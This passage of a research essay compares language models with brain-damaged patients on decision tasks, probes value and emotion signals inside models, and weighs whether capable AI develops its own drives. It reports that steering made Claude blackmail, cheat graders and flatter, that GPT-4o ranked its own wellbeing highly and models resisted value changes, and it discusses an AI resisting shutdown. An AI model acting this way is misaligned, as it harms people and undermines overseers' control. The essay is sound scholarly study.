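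The third game was a version of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Elliot had passed. Four models did better than people, and DeepSeek did as well as people. Claude, Gemini and o4-mini made more errors by sticking to an old rule than by choosing at random, whereas people did the reverse. Some errors of the first kind are unavoidable, because a player can't know that the rule has changed until the old one fails. A player who makes few careless mistakes will therefore make mostly errors of this kind, so the models' pattern may not be a sign of rigidity.

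### What the fitted numbers mean

Li and colleagues also fitted a mathematical model of learning to the choices in the Iowa game. It first turns each result *x* into a subjective value *u*:

u = xˢ for a gain, and u = −λ|x|ˢ for a loss

The exponent *s* determines how much the size of a result matters, and λ determines how heavily losses count against gains. The running value *E* of each deck then changes after every round:

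E_new = A × E_old + u if the player chose that deck, and E_new = A × E_old if not

*A* is the share of the old value carried over to each new round, although Li and colleagues call it a learning rate. When *A* is higher, earlier outcomes affect the value for longer.

| Player | Memory (A) | Sensitivity to size (s) | Loss aversion (λ) | Good decks, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.71 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 62% |
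| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.17 | 97% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.19 | 97% |
| o4-mini | 0.90 | 0.82 | 1.49 | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 1.87 | 97% |

On these figures, after ten more rounds a result keeps only 3% of its weight for people (0.71¹⁰) but 80% for DeepSeek. The difference in *s* is just as large. In the original game, deck B's $1,250 penalty is 25 times as large as a $50 penalty from deck C. It would count only 2.8 times as much with people's exponent, but 14 to 21 times as much with the models' exponents. A player who remembers old losses and registers their full size will soon give up deck B.

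Loss aversion seems to matter less. GPT-4o's λ is below 1, which means that losses counted for less than equal gains, yet it still beat people. A high λ means that this formula fits the choices best when losses get extra weight. It doesn't show that a model dreads losing, because a program that simply added up the points could produce similar choices.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, show that estimates of risk aversion can depend heavily on the formula used. They fitted two versions of a standard theory of risky choice to the same human answers, and both fitted about equally well. One version made people look strongly averse to risk (0.04 on a scale where 1 is neutral), while the other put them close to neutral (0.87). The task may also affect the results. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found almost no loss aversion in Qwen3 reasoning models offered simple 50/50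 gambles.

### Tests of newer models

The models Li and colleagues tested are now old, with the latest dating from April 2025. Ge and colleagues tested 20 models, including the newer GPT-5.1, on choices between two gambles. Sometimes the models saw the exact odds. Other times they saw only a list of 20 or 100 past results, which is closer to the Iowa game.

The models fell into two groups. The leading reasoning models, which train on long worked solutions, made choices that correlated at 0.86 or more with those of an ideal player who always maximises the expected payoff. The correlation was below 0.5 for conversational models, whose choices often changed when the options were reordered or gains were switched to losses. Comparisons between related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning explains much of this difference. The experiment used only three basic pairs of gambles,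 but the result suggests that a model can become good at choosing under risk by learning to calculate.

Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, tested four small open models of 4 to 20 billion parameters on the Iowa Gambling Task. All shifted towards the good decks over the first 40 rounds. The ones that learned most like people wrote themselves short notes on strategy after seeing their results.

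Ho and colleagues also tried to induce moods in the models. Before the game, a model wrote a scene that would make someone happy, sad, anxious or angry, without naming the emotion, and the scene stayed in its prompt as it played. In an earlier human study, a happy mood had made people improve sooner. The scenes had no significant effect on the models on average, but angry ones had an effect in some combinations of model and set-up. They made one version of Qwen2.5 settle on a single deck about 11 rounds earlier, but made GPT-oss-20b explore for longer. After a bad start, an angry scene also made GPT-oss-20b more likely to stay with the bad decks.

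These results are weak evidence about emotion itself. A scene in the prompt may barely change a model's internal processing, and a modest effect would be easy to miss with only 18 games per condition. Experiments that alter emotion-related signals inside a model are a more direct test.

### How far the comparison with patients goes

The models' success shows that a player can learn which decks to avoid without having a body or anything a clinician would recognise as an emotional response. This is stronger evidence against the bodily version of reading 4 than the results from patients with autonomic failure, who still had some bodily feedback.

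But the models had a much easier task than Elliot did. At every turn, the prompt listed all their earlier choices with the reward and penalty for each, and they had to write down a reason before choosing. A person has to remember past results, and even clever people couldn't work out the decks' net results in their heads, but a model can add them up from the prompt. The task may therefore have tested arithmetic instead of rough impressions.

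The models may also have recognised the game. Li and colleagues kept the loan of 2,000 and the Iowa group's hint about avoiding the worst options, so a model trained on descriptions of the task could have guessed the rest. Familiarity may have given the models a head start, but it can't be the whole explanation, because they got better as the game went on.

As in the human version, the instructions supplied the goal, so the result isn't evidence for or against reading 3 (standing drives). It also doesn't settle reading 2 (an internal value signal), because a simple rule could produce the same choices.

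Models, too, can have information about which option is bad and still fail to avoid it. *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* reports that in a much simpler choice between two paths, a model with a billion parameters chose at about chance level even though its prompt indicated that one path was bad. Its preferences for certain colours and positions interfered. This resembles the result for the three patients who understood the Iowa game and kept losing, though a very small model may simply be bad at using what it reads.

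### A program built to imitate patients

In *BioLLMAgent*, Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine a conventional learning model with a language model to try to reproduce human mistakes. The learning model tracks how much each deck pays and, separately, how often it wins. It learns at different speeds from gains and losses, and it tends to repeat recent choices. Zuo and colleagues fitted it to the choices of 350 people, including 38 amphetamine users and 43 heroin users. The language model plays the whole game in a given role. Its average choices become a fixed preference for each deck, which counts for a quarter of the final decision.

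The program's choices closely match those of the people it imitates, but nearly all of that match comes from the learning model. In the main comparison, the language model had instructions to choose evenly among the decks. If it complies, it favors no deck and contributes almost nothing to the program's choices. When the prompt instead identified the good decks, the program chose better, as one would expect.

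*BioLLMAgent* shows that a system with explicit values can play as badly as people with an addiction if it learns from gains and losses in the wrong proportions. This agrees with the evidence that patients with vmPFC damage still form values but revise them badly. However, none of the people in the data had brain lesions, so the program isn't a model of Elliot.

### Whether models have preferences of their own

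In all these games, someone else set the goal. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested what models prefer when nobody sets one, by asking 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers asked each question several times with the options in both orders.

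They then looked for a set of utilities, numbers for how much a model favours each outcome, that would explain the answers. Their method treats the utility of an outcome as varying around an average μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model chooses *x* 84% of the time.

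Such utilities predicted the answers of larger models more accurately. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a circle of the kind Fellows and Farah looked for in their patients, compared with the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each pair. The largest models' preferences over gambles also roughly matched the average utility of the possible outcomes. When these models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, they named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

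Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also more averse to future changes in their values. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have already emerged in AIs.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, challenged this conclusion by letting a model say it was indifferent between two outcomes. They report that the main findings then failed to replicate. They also gave five models an opinion survey and changed only its format, for example by reversing the order of the answer options. The models' responses often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries. A forced choice can make a trivial leaning look like a firm preference, which matters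 most for claims about whose life is worth more.

Models also contradict themselves when asked the same question again. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) asked two models each subjective question five times, with settings that keep randomness low, and more than half of the questions got inconsistent answers. A model can be this inconsistent and still favour one answer strongly. If it chooses between two answers and gives one of them 85% of the time, there is a 56% chance that its five answers won't all match. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over repeated answers, so they could find an orderly ranking despite such inconsistency.

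### Preferences that change with the task

Averaging doesn't help if a model's ranking of the outcomes depends on its task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 50 outcomes and five models, including the more recent Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models faced the same choices both as a bare question and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

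Rankings from different tasks were similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, partly because nearly every ranking put nuclear war near the bottom. But 61% of the outcomes moved significantly between at least two of the tasks. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another also varied, and for the median pair of outcomes the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. For six of seven world regions, Claude ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay, but it did so for none of them when asked the bare question.

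In a related test of preferences between countries, changing the task affected the results much more than rewording the question or changing the randomness setting, so the shifts between tasks aren't just noise. They may still not be changes in preference, because a model writing a Reddit post may be predicting what a Reddit user would say. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish between these explanations.

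The same ambiguity affects the gap between the principles models state and the choices they make. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked four models which general principle they favoured and then gave them concrete situations. The models' choices often departed from the stated principle, and a small change in the prompt could reverse those choices.

Models therefore seem to have fairly stable broad preferences whose details depend on the situation. This is enough for reading 1, which requires only some ranking of options, but it falls well short of a standing drive. In all these experiments the model expressed a preference because somebody asked, and none tested whether GPT-4o would act to protect its own wellbeing when nobody had raised the subject.

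### Pursuing a goal that someone else has set

A model can also fail to use its abilities toward a goal it has been given. Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities in this way. They first tested a model on the separate parts of a task, such as gathering information and carrying out a plan, and worked out how well it should do on the whole task if it used those skills fully. They then compared this with its actual performance. If random choices would earn 10 points and full use of its skills would earn 90, a model that earns 50 has used half of its potential.

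Most of the models, which came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, fell short of their potential. The shortfall was fairly consistent from task to task, and prompts meant to motivate the models made only a moderate difference. The models may resemble KD, who could move his eyes quickly but didn't do so when offered money. The shortfall could equally come from trouble combining skills, like that of the patients who could do each errand on a shopping street but not manage the whole list.

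In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) studied whether models keep to a goal over a long task. They gave agents a goal at the start of a simulated stock-trading job, then put them under pressure to pursue a competing one. All the agents drifted to some extent. In the hardest setting, the best agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel.

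An agent can drift from its goal without having a rival one. Arike and colleagues found that drift correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns from earlier in the record, which looks more like habit than desire. The agent that kept to its goal didn't need a drive of its own either. Patients with basal ganglia damage often needed repeated urging to finish a task, but an agent's instructions can stay in its prompt and remind it at every step.

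## Value and emotion signals inside language models

A model that plays the Iowa game well could be tracking the value of each deck or following a simple rule, and its choices alone aren't enough to tell which. Researchers can settle such questions more directly in a machine than in a patient, because they can read and change the machine's internal state. At each layer of its network, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small separate program trained to detect something from these numbers, such as whether the text is in French. Researchers can also silence some of the numbers by setting them to zero, much as a lesion silences brain tissue, or steer the model by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, to its activations.

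### Neurons that predict success

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for something like a value function inside models that solve mathematics problems. They thought a capable model might contain one because an identity links an ideal policy to its values. They define the value of an unfinished answer as the model's chance of getting the problem right if it continues. This measures expected success, not how much the model wants to succeed. A student, for example, can know that she has a 30% chance of passing an exam she doesn't care about.

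Xu and colleagues trained a probe to predict from one layer's activations whether the model would succeed. They trained each prediction to match the next one, and the last to match the grade. They then removed the inputs that the probe relied on least. Its predictions hardly got worse, even with fewer than 1% of the layer's activations as input. They call the remaining inputs value neurons, although each is only a position in the layer's list of activations.

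The value neurons' forecasts were modestly accurate before the model had written anything. In 67% of comparisons across four models and two tests, a problem that the model went on to solve got a higher forecast than one it failed. Guessing would give 50%. Question length alone gave 62%, and for one model it predicted success on the mathematics test better than the value neurons did. The early forecasts may therefore partly reflect how hard a question looks. By the end of the answer, the value neurons' forecasts were mostly above 80% on the same measure.

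Xu and colleagues also found what they call dopamine neurons, named after the brain cells that respond when a reward is better or worse than expected. These track how much each paragraph changes the chance of success, so a paragraph that raises it from 0.4 to 0.7 counts as +0.3. One of them peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake. When a probe that read such neurons was used to pick the best of four continuations after each paragraph, the average accuracy of three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for random picks. But the researchers' search procedure used the signal here, so this result doesn't show that a model uses it by itself.

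To find out, they silenced the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The intact model scored 75.2% on a math test. The table compares the damage with that from silencing the same number of neurons chosen at random, by a next-token probe, or by Wanda, a standard measure of importance.

| Layer | Value neurons silenced | Random neurons | Next-token neurons | Neurons chosen by Wanda |
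|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 65.8% |

Silencing the value neurons in layer 2 also reduced the score on easier mathematics problems from 93.0% to 52.8%, and on science questions from 82.2% to 66.2%. Scores on two tests of factual recall changed little, rising from 42.6% to 46.2% on one and falling from 27.2% to 24.2% on the other. Like Elliot, the model largely kept its factual knowledge, but unlike him, it became worse at solving problems on paper.

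### Whether the model needs the signal

Xu and colleagues call these results preliminary. A probe trained on different answers might select different neurons, and some of the selected neurons might matter because their activations are unusually large, not because they carry value. In layer 2, silencing neurons that other researchers had singled out as large or influential did much less harm, lowering the mathematics score to 65.8% at worst. But the largest drop was in layer 5, which that comparison didn't cover. Xu and colleagues also haven't tested models with more than 32 billion parameters, or tasks without a clear right answer.

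A drop in performance is hard to interpret even if the right neurons were silenced. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) took small networks trained on tasks such as counting open brackets, removed the direction that a probe had used, and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe did as well as the old one in every case. If a network stores the same fact twice, deleting one copy will ruin its performance only if the network uses that copy. The fact is still there either way, so neither result shows whether the network needed it.

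Jiang's remedy is to keep removing directions until no new probe of the same kind can find the information, then compare the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their relative accuracy this way, but less than 3% when random directions were removed. The same check would improve the value-neuron study. The pruning shows that 1% of the neurons are enough to predict success, but the other 99% may contain the same information. If a new probe could still predict success after the value neurons were silenced, the model may have failed because those neurons also serve another function.

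Answer length may also be a simpler explanation for the contrast with factual recall. A solution to a mathematics problem may take hundreds of tokens, while a fact takes only a few. If the damage added a 0.2% chance of a fatal error at each token, a 500-token answer would avoid such an error 37% of the time and a five-token answer 99% of the time. Testing the damaged model on a long task that needs little reasoning, such as copying out a passage, would help to rule this out.

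Reading 2 requires an internal value signal. The study is good evidence that such a signal exists and weaker evidence that the model depends on it. The signal does not seem to come from reinforcement learning alone. Roughly 45% of the top value neurons in the original Qwen model were also top value neurons in versions trained with reinforcement learning, compared with 1% expected by chance. The study doesn't bear on readings 3 and 4, since a model could forecast success without having a lasting aim or a feeling.

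### Pushing a model's sense of progress and preference

Steering can show more directly that a signal influences behaviour. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, reviews an experiment in which Han and colleagues trained a small model to walk through a maze of emojis, where one emoji earned a reward and another a penalty. The difference between the model's activations at these two emojis gave a direction that also tracked whether it was answering mathematics questions correctly. Shifting the activations towards the penalty end of this direction made the model less confident, more likely to refuse requests and prone to loops of self-correction ("Wait — no, that's not right"). The same shift had the same effects in models that had not been trained on the maze, so the direction existed before the maze training.

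This is close to the early warning Sutskever had in mind, but the loops interrupted sound reasoning, and nobody has shown that normal levels of the signal improve reasoning. Williams also points out that a calm chess player can track how a game is going without much pleasure or displeasure.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), Gilg and colleagues identified a "preference vector" in a Gemma model, a signal that ranks options. When they added it to the description of one task and subtracted it from the description of another, the model chose a given task about 1% or 99% of the time, depending on the direction. Random vectors of the same size had no effect. This is strong evidence that the vector can control choice. Yet Williams notes that removing the vector left the model's ordinary choices essentially unchanged, and that steering had no effect in a larger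 Qwen model. By Jiang's argument, the unchanged choices don't prove that the model can do without a preference signal, because other copies may remain.

The preferences also changed when the model played a different character, so they are poor evidence of a standing drive. According to Williams, Ren and colleagues came a little closer to testing for such a drive by giving models a tool for ending a conversation. Models tended to use it more in the kinds of conversation they said made them less happy. The link was much stronger in some models than others, and training to avoid inappropriate topics could explain both the reports and the exits. Nobody has shown, by silencing a drive, that a model needs it to plan, as reading 3 would require.

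### Emotion concepts in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for emotions inside Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. They averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They then removed patterns that also varied in neutral text, which left one vector per emotion.

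The emotion vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain, raising only the dose from safe to dangerous changed how active the vectors were. The main dimension along which the vectors differ correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is.

Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and converted its choices into Elo scores. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. The model tended to prefer activities that more strongly activated the "blissful" vector (r = 0.71) and to avoid those that more strongly activated the "hostile" vector (r = −0.74).

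Next they added an emotion vector to the words for half of the activities. "Blissful" raised the Elo scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. An activity that had been evenly matched with another would then win about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors they tried, those that predicted preference better also tended to shift it more (r = 0.85).

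The vectors affected behavior as well as stated preferences. Strengthening the "desperate" vector made the model more likely to blackmail someone who stood in its way and to cheat on tests by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Jared Glover, an engineer at CapSen Robotics, writes in *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* that cheating increased 14-fold, which could mean a rise from 1% to 14% or from 5% to 70%. Strengthening the "loving" vector increased flattery.

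These experiments show that emotion signals can change what a model chooses, but not that a model needs them to choose well. The model chose worse when its desperation signal was strong. To test whether a model needs these signals, researchers would have to remove the emotion vectors, confirm with new probes that the emotion information was gone, and see whether the model could still carry out long and unfamiliar tasks. Removing the same number of vectors for unrelated concepts, such as colours or professions, would show how much of any damage was specific to emotion.

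### Emotions learned from human text

One objection is that Claude has these signals because it learned to imitate people. Sofroniew and colleagues largely agree about this origin. A model can better predict what a frustrated customer will write next if it represents the frustration. Later training teaches the model to play an assistant, which they compare to a character in a novel, and the model draws on what it learned about people to play that character. They don't claim that the model feels anything.

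Blackmail by a model harms the victim even when the model is imitating emotions from human writing. But the imitation greatly weakens the results as support for the claim that a planner must have emotions (reading 4). A model trained on human writing would probably represent emotions whether or not planning required them, just as it represents hunger. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, had no human writing to learn emotions from and still plans many moves ahead. A fairer test would be to train two language models, one on ordinary text and one on text with as little emotion as possible, and compare how well they plan.

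Williams doubts that the vectors work as the model's own emotions. The same vectors respond to the emotions of the assistant, the user and characters in stories, whereas people experience their own fear differently from someone else's. The vectors might be closer to beliefs about what a character feels, since a novelist can keep track of a character's fear without being afraid. Williams accepts that other parts of the model might treat the assistant's emotions in a special way, but nobody has found such a mechanism.

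The link between pleasantness and motivation is also uncertain. People normally seek what feels pleasant and avoid what feels unpleasant. Yet adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector made Claude less likely to blackmail, so the difference between good and bad feelings can't by itself explain the behaviour. Williams adds that the experiments used vectors for individual emotions and never steered along the pleasantness dimension itself. They also did not test for the effects moods have on people's attention, memory and judgement of ambiguous situations. Goldenberg and Gross's standard, on which emotions reorganise attention and prime action, is therefore largely untested.

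### An emotional memory for a small model

Glover tried to build a somatic marker into Gemma 3 1B, a model with a billion parameters. He found 310 features of its activations that responded to emotional passages but not to neutral ones. When the model read about an experience, his program stored the 50 features that most distinguished that experience from others. If a later situation resembled that experience, the program added the stored pattern, which he calls an echo, back into the model's activations.

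In the decision-making test, the model chose between a blue path, where earlier travellers had suffered injuries and delays, and a red path, where they had arrived safely. Each condition had 40 valid responses, half with the blue path first and half with the red path first.

| What the model received | Glover's label | Good choices |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Amnesia | 20% |
| Echo only | Artificial | 22% |
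| Knowledge in words only | vmPFC patient | 52% |
| Knowledge and echo | Healthy human | 80% |

Glover concludes that the echo turns knowledge into action, as Damasio's theory would predict. The difference between 52% and 80% is only 11 choices out of 40, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 47 percentage points.

The echo's effect depended on which path came first. When the blue path came first, the echo raised good choices from 10% to 70%. When the red path came first, the model chose well 95% of the time with knowledge alone and 90% with the echo added, as calculated from the totals. The echo helped only when the model's biases towards blue and towards the first path both favoured the wrong choice, so it may have worked by disrupting those biases. This differs from Elliot's difficulty, which did not depend on the order of his options.

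Glover also tuned the strength of the echo on this kind of choice. Below 0.15 on his scale, the echo had no effect. At 0.20, it raised good choices from 15% to 67%, so he used that strength in the main test. A setting chosen because it worked well on one task tends to work less well on a new one. About half of the responses at 0.20 also turned into unrelated stories. In an earlier trial with the echo of love, the model output "McQuack!" after suggesting dinner, painting and dancing for the evening.

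The echo mattered less in a second experiment. The model continued stories set in places that resembled a dangerous warehouse district to varying degrees, and a different model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated how threatening each story was without knowing the condition. The echo alone made the ratings rise more steeply with similarity (a slope of 0.80, compared with 0.56 for no memory). Knowledge in words had a larger effect (1.20), and adding the echo to it did not increase the slope further (1.13).

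Only the label "vmPFC patient" supports the comparison with patients, since Glover did not damage the model in that condition. The model still had all its emotion features, and the verbal reminder in the story experiment could well have activated them by calling the past events "frightening and painful". A closer imitation of a patient would give the model the same knowledge but suppress its emotion features. If its choices then became worse, that would be evidence for a functional form of reading 4, at least in models trained on human text. The current result shows that an extra internal signal can help a weak model overcome a bias. This fits reading 2 at best, and a larger model might follow the verbal warning without the extra signal.

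### Emotional pushes and random ones

The experiment also lacks a comparison with a random echo. Any push of the same strength might weaken the model's tendency to take the first path, so that its knowledge determines the choice. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) give a reason to take this possibility seriously in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*. They steered 23 models with up to 4 billion parameters, including Gemma 3 1B, using vectors for anger, happiness, fear, disgust, sadness and surprise derived from people's descriptions of emotional events. The models then made choices in standard games about trust, cooperation and bidding, with scenarios drawn from strategy games or ordinary jobs.

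Lin and colleagues measured the average size of the change in a model's choice as a share of the possible range. They also measured how far the choices moved in the direction that research on people predicts, such as towards more trust when happy. The following figures are for models that answered without step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Size of change, emotion vectors | Size of change, random vectors | Change in the human direction, emotion vectors | Change in the human direction, random vectors |
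|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.199 | 0.203 | 0.003 | −0.001 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.227 | 0.238 | 0.074 | 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.373 | 0.369 | 0.039 | 0.002 |

Random vectors changed the choices about as much as emotion vectors did. In Llama and Qwen, the emotion vectors also produced a small shift in the same direction as in humans, which random vectors did not, so they carried some emotional meaning. In Gemma 3 1B, they produced almost no such shift. Glover used a different method and a later layer, so his echo might do better, but he would need to compare it with the effect of random vectors to show this.

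It is also unclear how well the vectors induced the intended emotions. To check, Lin and colleagues steered one layer at a time in Qwen2.5 models and asked the models how they felt. At a strength of 1, which is within the range used in the games, "anger" became the most likely answer in 20 of 88 layers, but "fear", "sadness", "disgust" and "surprise" never did. In the games, they steered many layers at once, which may have worked better.

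In 18 of the 23 models, emotional steering changed choices more when the model reasoned step by step, perhaps because an early disturbance could build up over the longer text. This is evidence that emotion vectors can interfere with decisions, but not that the models need them.

### A closer comparison with patients

Research on language loss could guide more convincing machine versions of the patient studies. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) compares the errors of deliberately damaged models with those of people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain injury. Adding noise to parts of a model reproduced the patients' error patterns better than removing those parts or setting them to zero. The results of zeroing also depended much more on which units the researchers picked. This is another reason for caution about the value neurons,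 which Xu and colleagues silenced by setting them to zero.

A similar study of value could add increasing amounts of noise to a model's value signal and have it play both the original Iowa game and Fellows and Farah's reshuffled version. Without a running record in its prompt, the model would have to rely on what it had learned about each deck, as Fellows and Farah's patients did. If it resembled those patients, it would fail the original game but pass the reshuffled one. If it failed both games and arithmetic as well, the noise would probably have damaged its thinking in general.

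## Whether highly capable AI can remain goal-free

An AI is goal-free if it has no lasting aims of its own, however well it carries out the aims people give it. A language model, for example, can carry a signal of how well its answer is going and still have no aim left once the answer is finished. Both sides of the debate can accept that such a system ranks options and tracks its progress. They disagree about reading 3, specifically whether a system that plans very well will develop standing drives that nobody meant to give it.

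### Drives that training does not reward

In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) argues that highly capable AI need not have goals. He compares how evolution and training select what survives. Evolution keeps or discards whole animals. Those that fail to look after themselves leave no descendants, so everything an animal's brain can do evolved to serve survival and reproduction. Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors on tasks, and developers keep the designs and data that give useful results, without scoring the model on whether it continues to exist.

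Drexler therefore expects "responsive agency" by default, where a system applies its intelligence when someone prompts it or gives it a role. He thinks this can hold at any level of ability. Even a system that learns from long experience doesn't need a self to preserve, because many copies can pool what they learn, and that knowledge outlasts each copy. He also argues that reward doesn't have to become something a model wants, since training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play.

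Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador had made a similar argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argued that people associate intelligence with a wish to dominate because both evolved in humans, and that a machine without that history has no reason to share the wish. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied with the example of a robot whose only job is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even though nobody gave it a survival instinct.

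Bostrom generalised this idea as instrumental convergence, the claim that staying in operation and acquiring resources would help with almost any final goal. Drexler answers that the claim applies only to systems that pursue final goals, a condition he says many people forget. This correction is fair, but Russell's robot would still have a reason to resist the off switch whenever it had a goal, even if that were only ten minutes a day. An agent with a six-month assignment would have that reason for six months.

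Drexler accepts that training can produce drives. Models learn from text by people who value their lives and seek power, and they can reproduce these patterns in contexts where they fit. He also lists reinforcement learning, designs that maintain goals over time, and economic pressure as possible sources of drives. He calls the result "contingent agency" because it depends on choices that developers could make differently. He worries more that selecting systems for pleasing people, which he compares to breeding domestic animals, will produce systems that harm people by giving them what they seem to want, as social media already does.

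### Intelligence as a model of the world

Jeff Hawkins, who founded the brain-research company Numenta, reaches a similar conclusion from anatomy. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he describes the neocortex, the outer sheet of the human brain, as an organ that learns a model of the world. Hunger, fear and other drives come from older structures underneath. A machine that copied the neocortex would have the model without the drives. Hawkins accepts that a machine needs some goals to act, but he thinks designers would have to supply them because intelligence doesn't produce them.

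Steve Byrnes, whose division of the brain Marblestone borrowed, accepts much of this anatomy but rejects the conclusion. He sees thinking as an activity that involves choices. A mathematician looking for a proof has to decide which idea to pursue, when to give it up and what to read next. Learning to predict one's surroundings doesn't teach how to make these choices, because a useful thought and a useless one may be equally easy to predict. In his view, a machine that finds new ideas therefore needs both a model of the world and something that marks some thoughts as more promising than others.

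The value-neuron research partly supports Byrnes, since it suggests that reasoning models contain predictions of their own success. But marking a thought as promising for a particular proof fits reading 2, whereas a standing drive would have to persist after the proof ended. Byrnes's argument makes it hard to believe that a machine could be inventive without evaluating anything, but it leaves open whether an inventive machine would have any drives when it had no task.

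In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a design that is meant to remain goal-free. One part would propose theories to explain its data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. The system would predict the effects of actions without taking any itself. It would also treat a sentence in its data as evidence that someone wrote it, rather than learning to write like that person, which should reduce the imitation that Drexler worries about. Bengio wants to use it for research and as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action when the predicted chance of harm is too high.

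A short program could turn such a predictor into an agent. Suppose the predictor estimates the chance that each flight gets the woman from Lisbon to Oslo on time. The program could request these estimates, book the flight with the highest estimate and repeat the process whenever something changed. The predictor would be as goal-free as before, but the combined system would pursue a goal the programmer supplied. So whether an AI counts as goal-free can depend on how much of the system one includes.

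Byrnes's objection also applies to the first part of Bengio's design. Few possible theories are good, so the system has to decide where to search. If it improves its search by trial and reward, it undergoes the kind of selection Byrnes describes, though again the selection could be confined to finding accurate theories.

Drexler proposes dividing action among models and people rather than avoiding it. Some models draw up alternative plans, others criticise them, people choose one, and further models carry out parts of it with limited authority and resources. Other systems monitor the results and prompt revisions. No single model needs to hold the overall aim. Drexler compares this to the way organisations already build large things, and concedes that it reduces some risks but leaves others unaddressed.

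### Steering around obstacles

The best-known argument on the other side starts from the fact that large projects rarely go to plan. In *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute observed that AI systems did badly on long, unfamiliar projects and also showed little sign of wanting anything. He thinks these are more or less the same fact. To finish a long project, a system must keep returning to its target whatever gets in the way, rather than switching to something new at every setback. This persistence is all he means by wanting "in the behaviorist sense".

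He illustrates this with a blender, an example he credits to his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky. Nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start to say that it does, whatever was going on inside it.

This definition makes wanting close to a description of competence, as Soares half admits when he calls his point almost tautological. It also covers aims that belong to someone else. A travel agent who rebooks a cancelled flight three times wants, in this sense, to get his client to Oslo, even though he may forget her by evening. The argument therefore supports persistence within a task but doesn't yet support reading 3.

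Soares's argument also needs a second claim, for which he says he offers even less argument. He claims that training a system to achieve X produces some kind of persistent wanting, though not necessarily for X. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but they ended up wanting good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. Their invention of birth control showed that they had never been aiming at descendants. A trained AI might likewise pursue various things that went along with success in training. It would then treat a person trying to shut it down as an obstacle.

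The analogy between evolution and training is weaker than it looks, because evolution could not give organisms instructions and could only build in desires that worked on average. A language model gets its task in words, and the task changes from one attempt to the next, so a lasting desire for any particular outcome would often lower its score. Such training seems more likely to produce a disposition to do whatever the prompt asks. However, a disposition to do whatever gets a high score would score just as well, and the two dispositions lead to different behavior when the grader makes mistakes.

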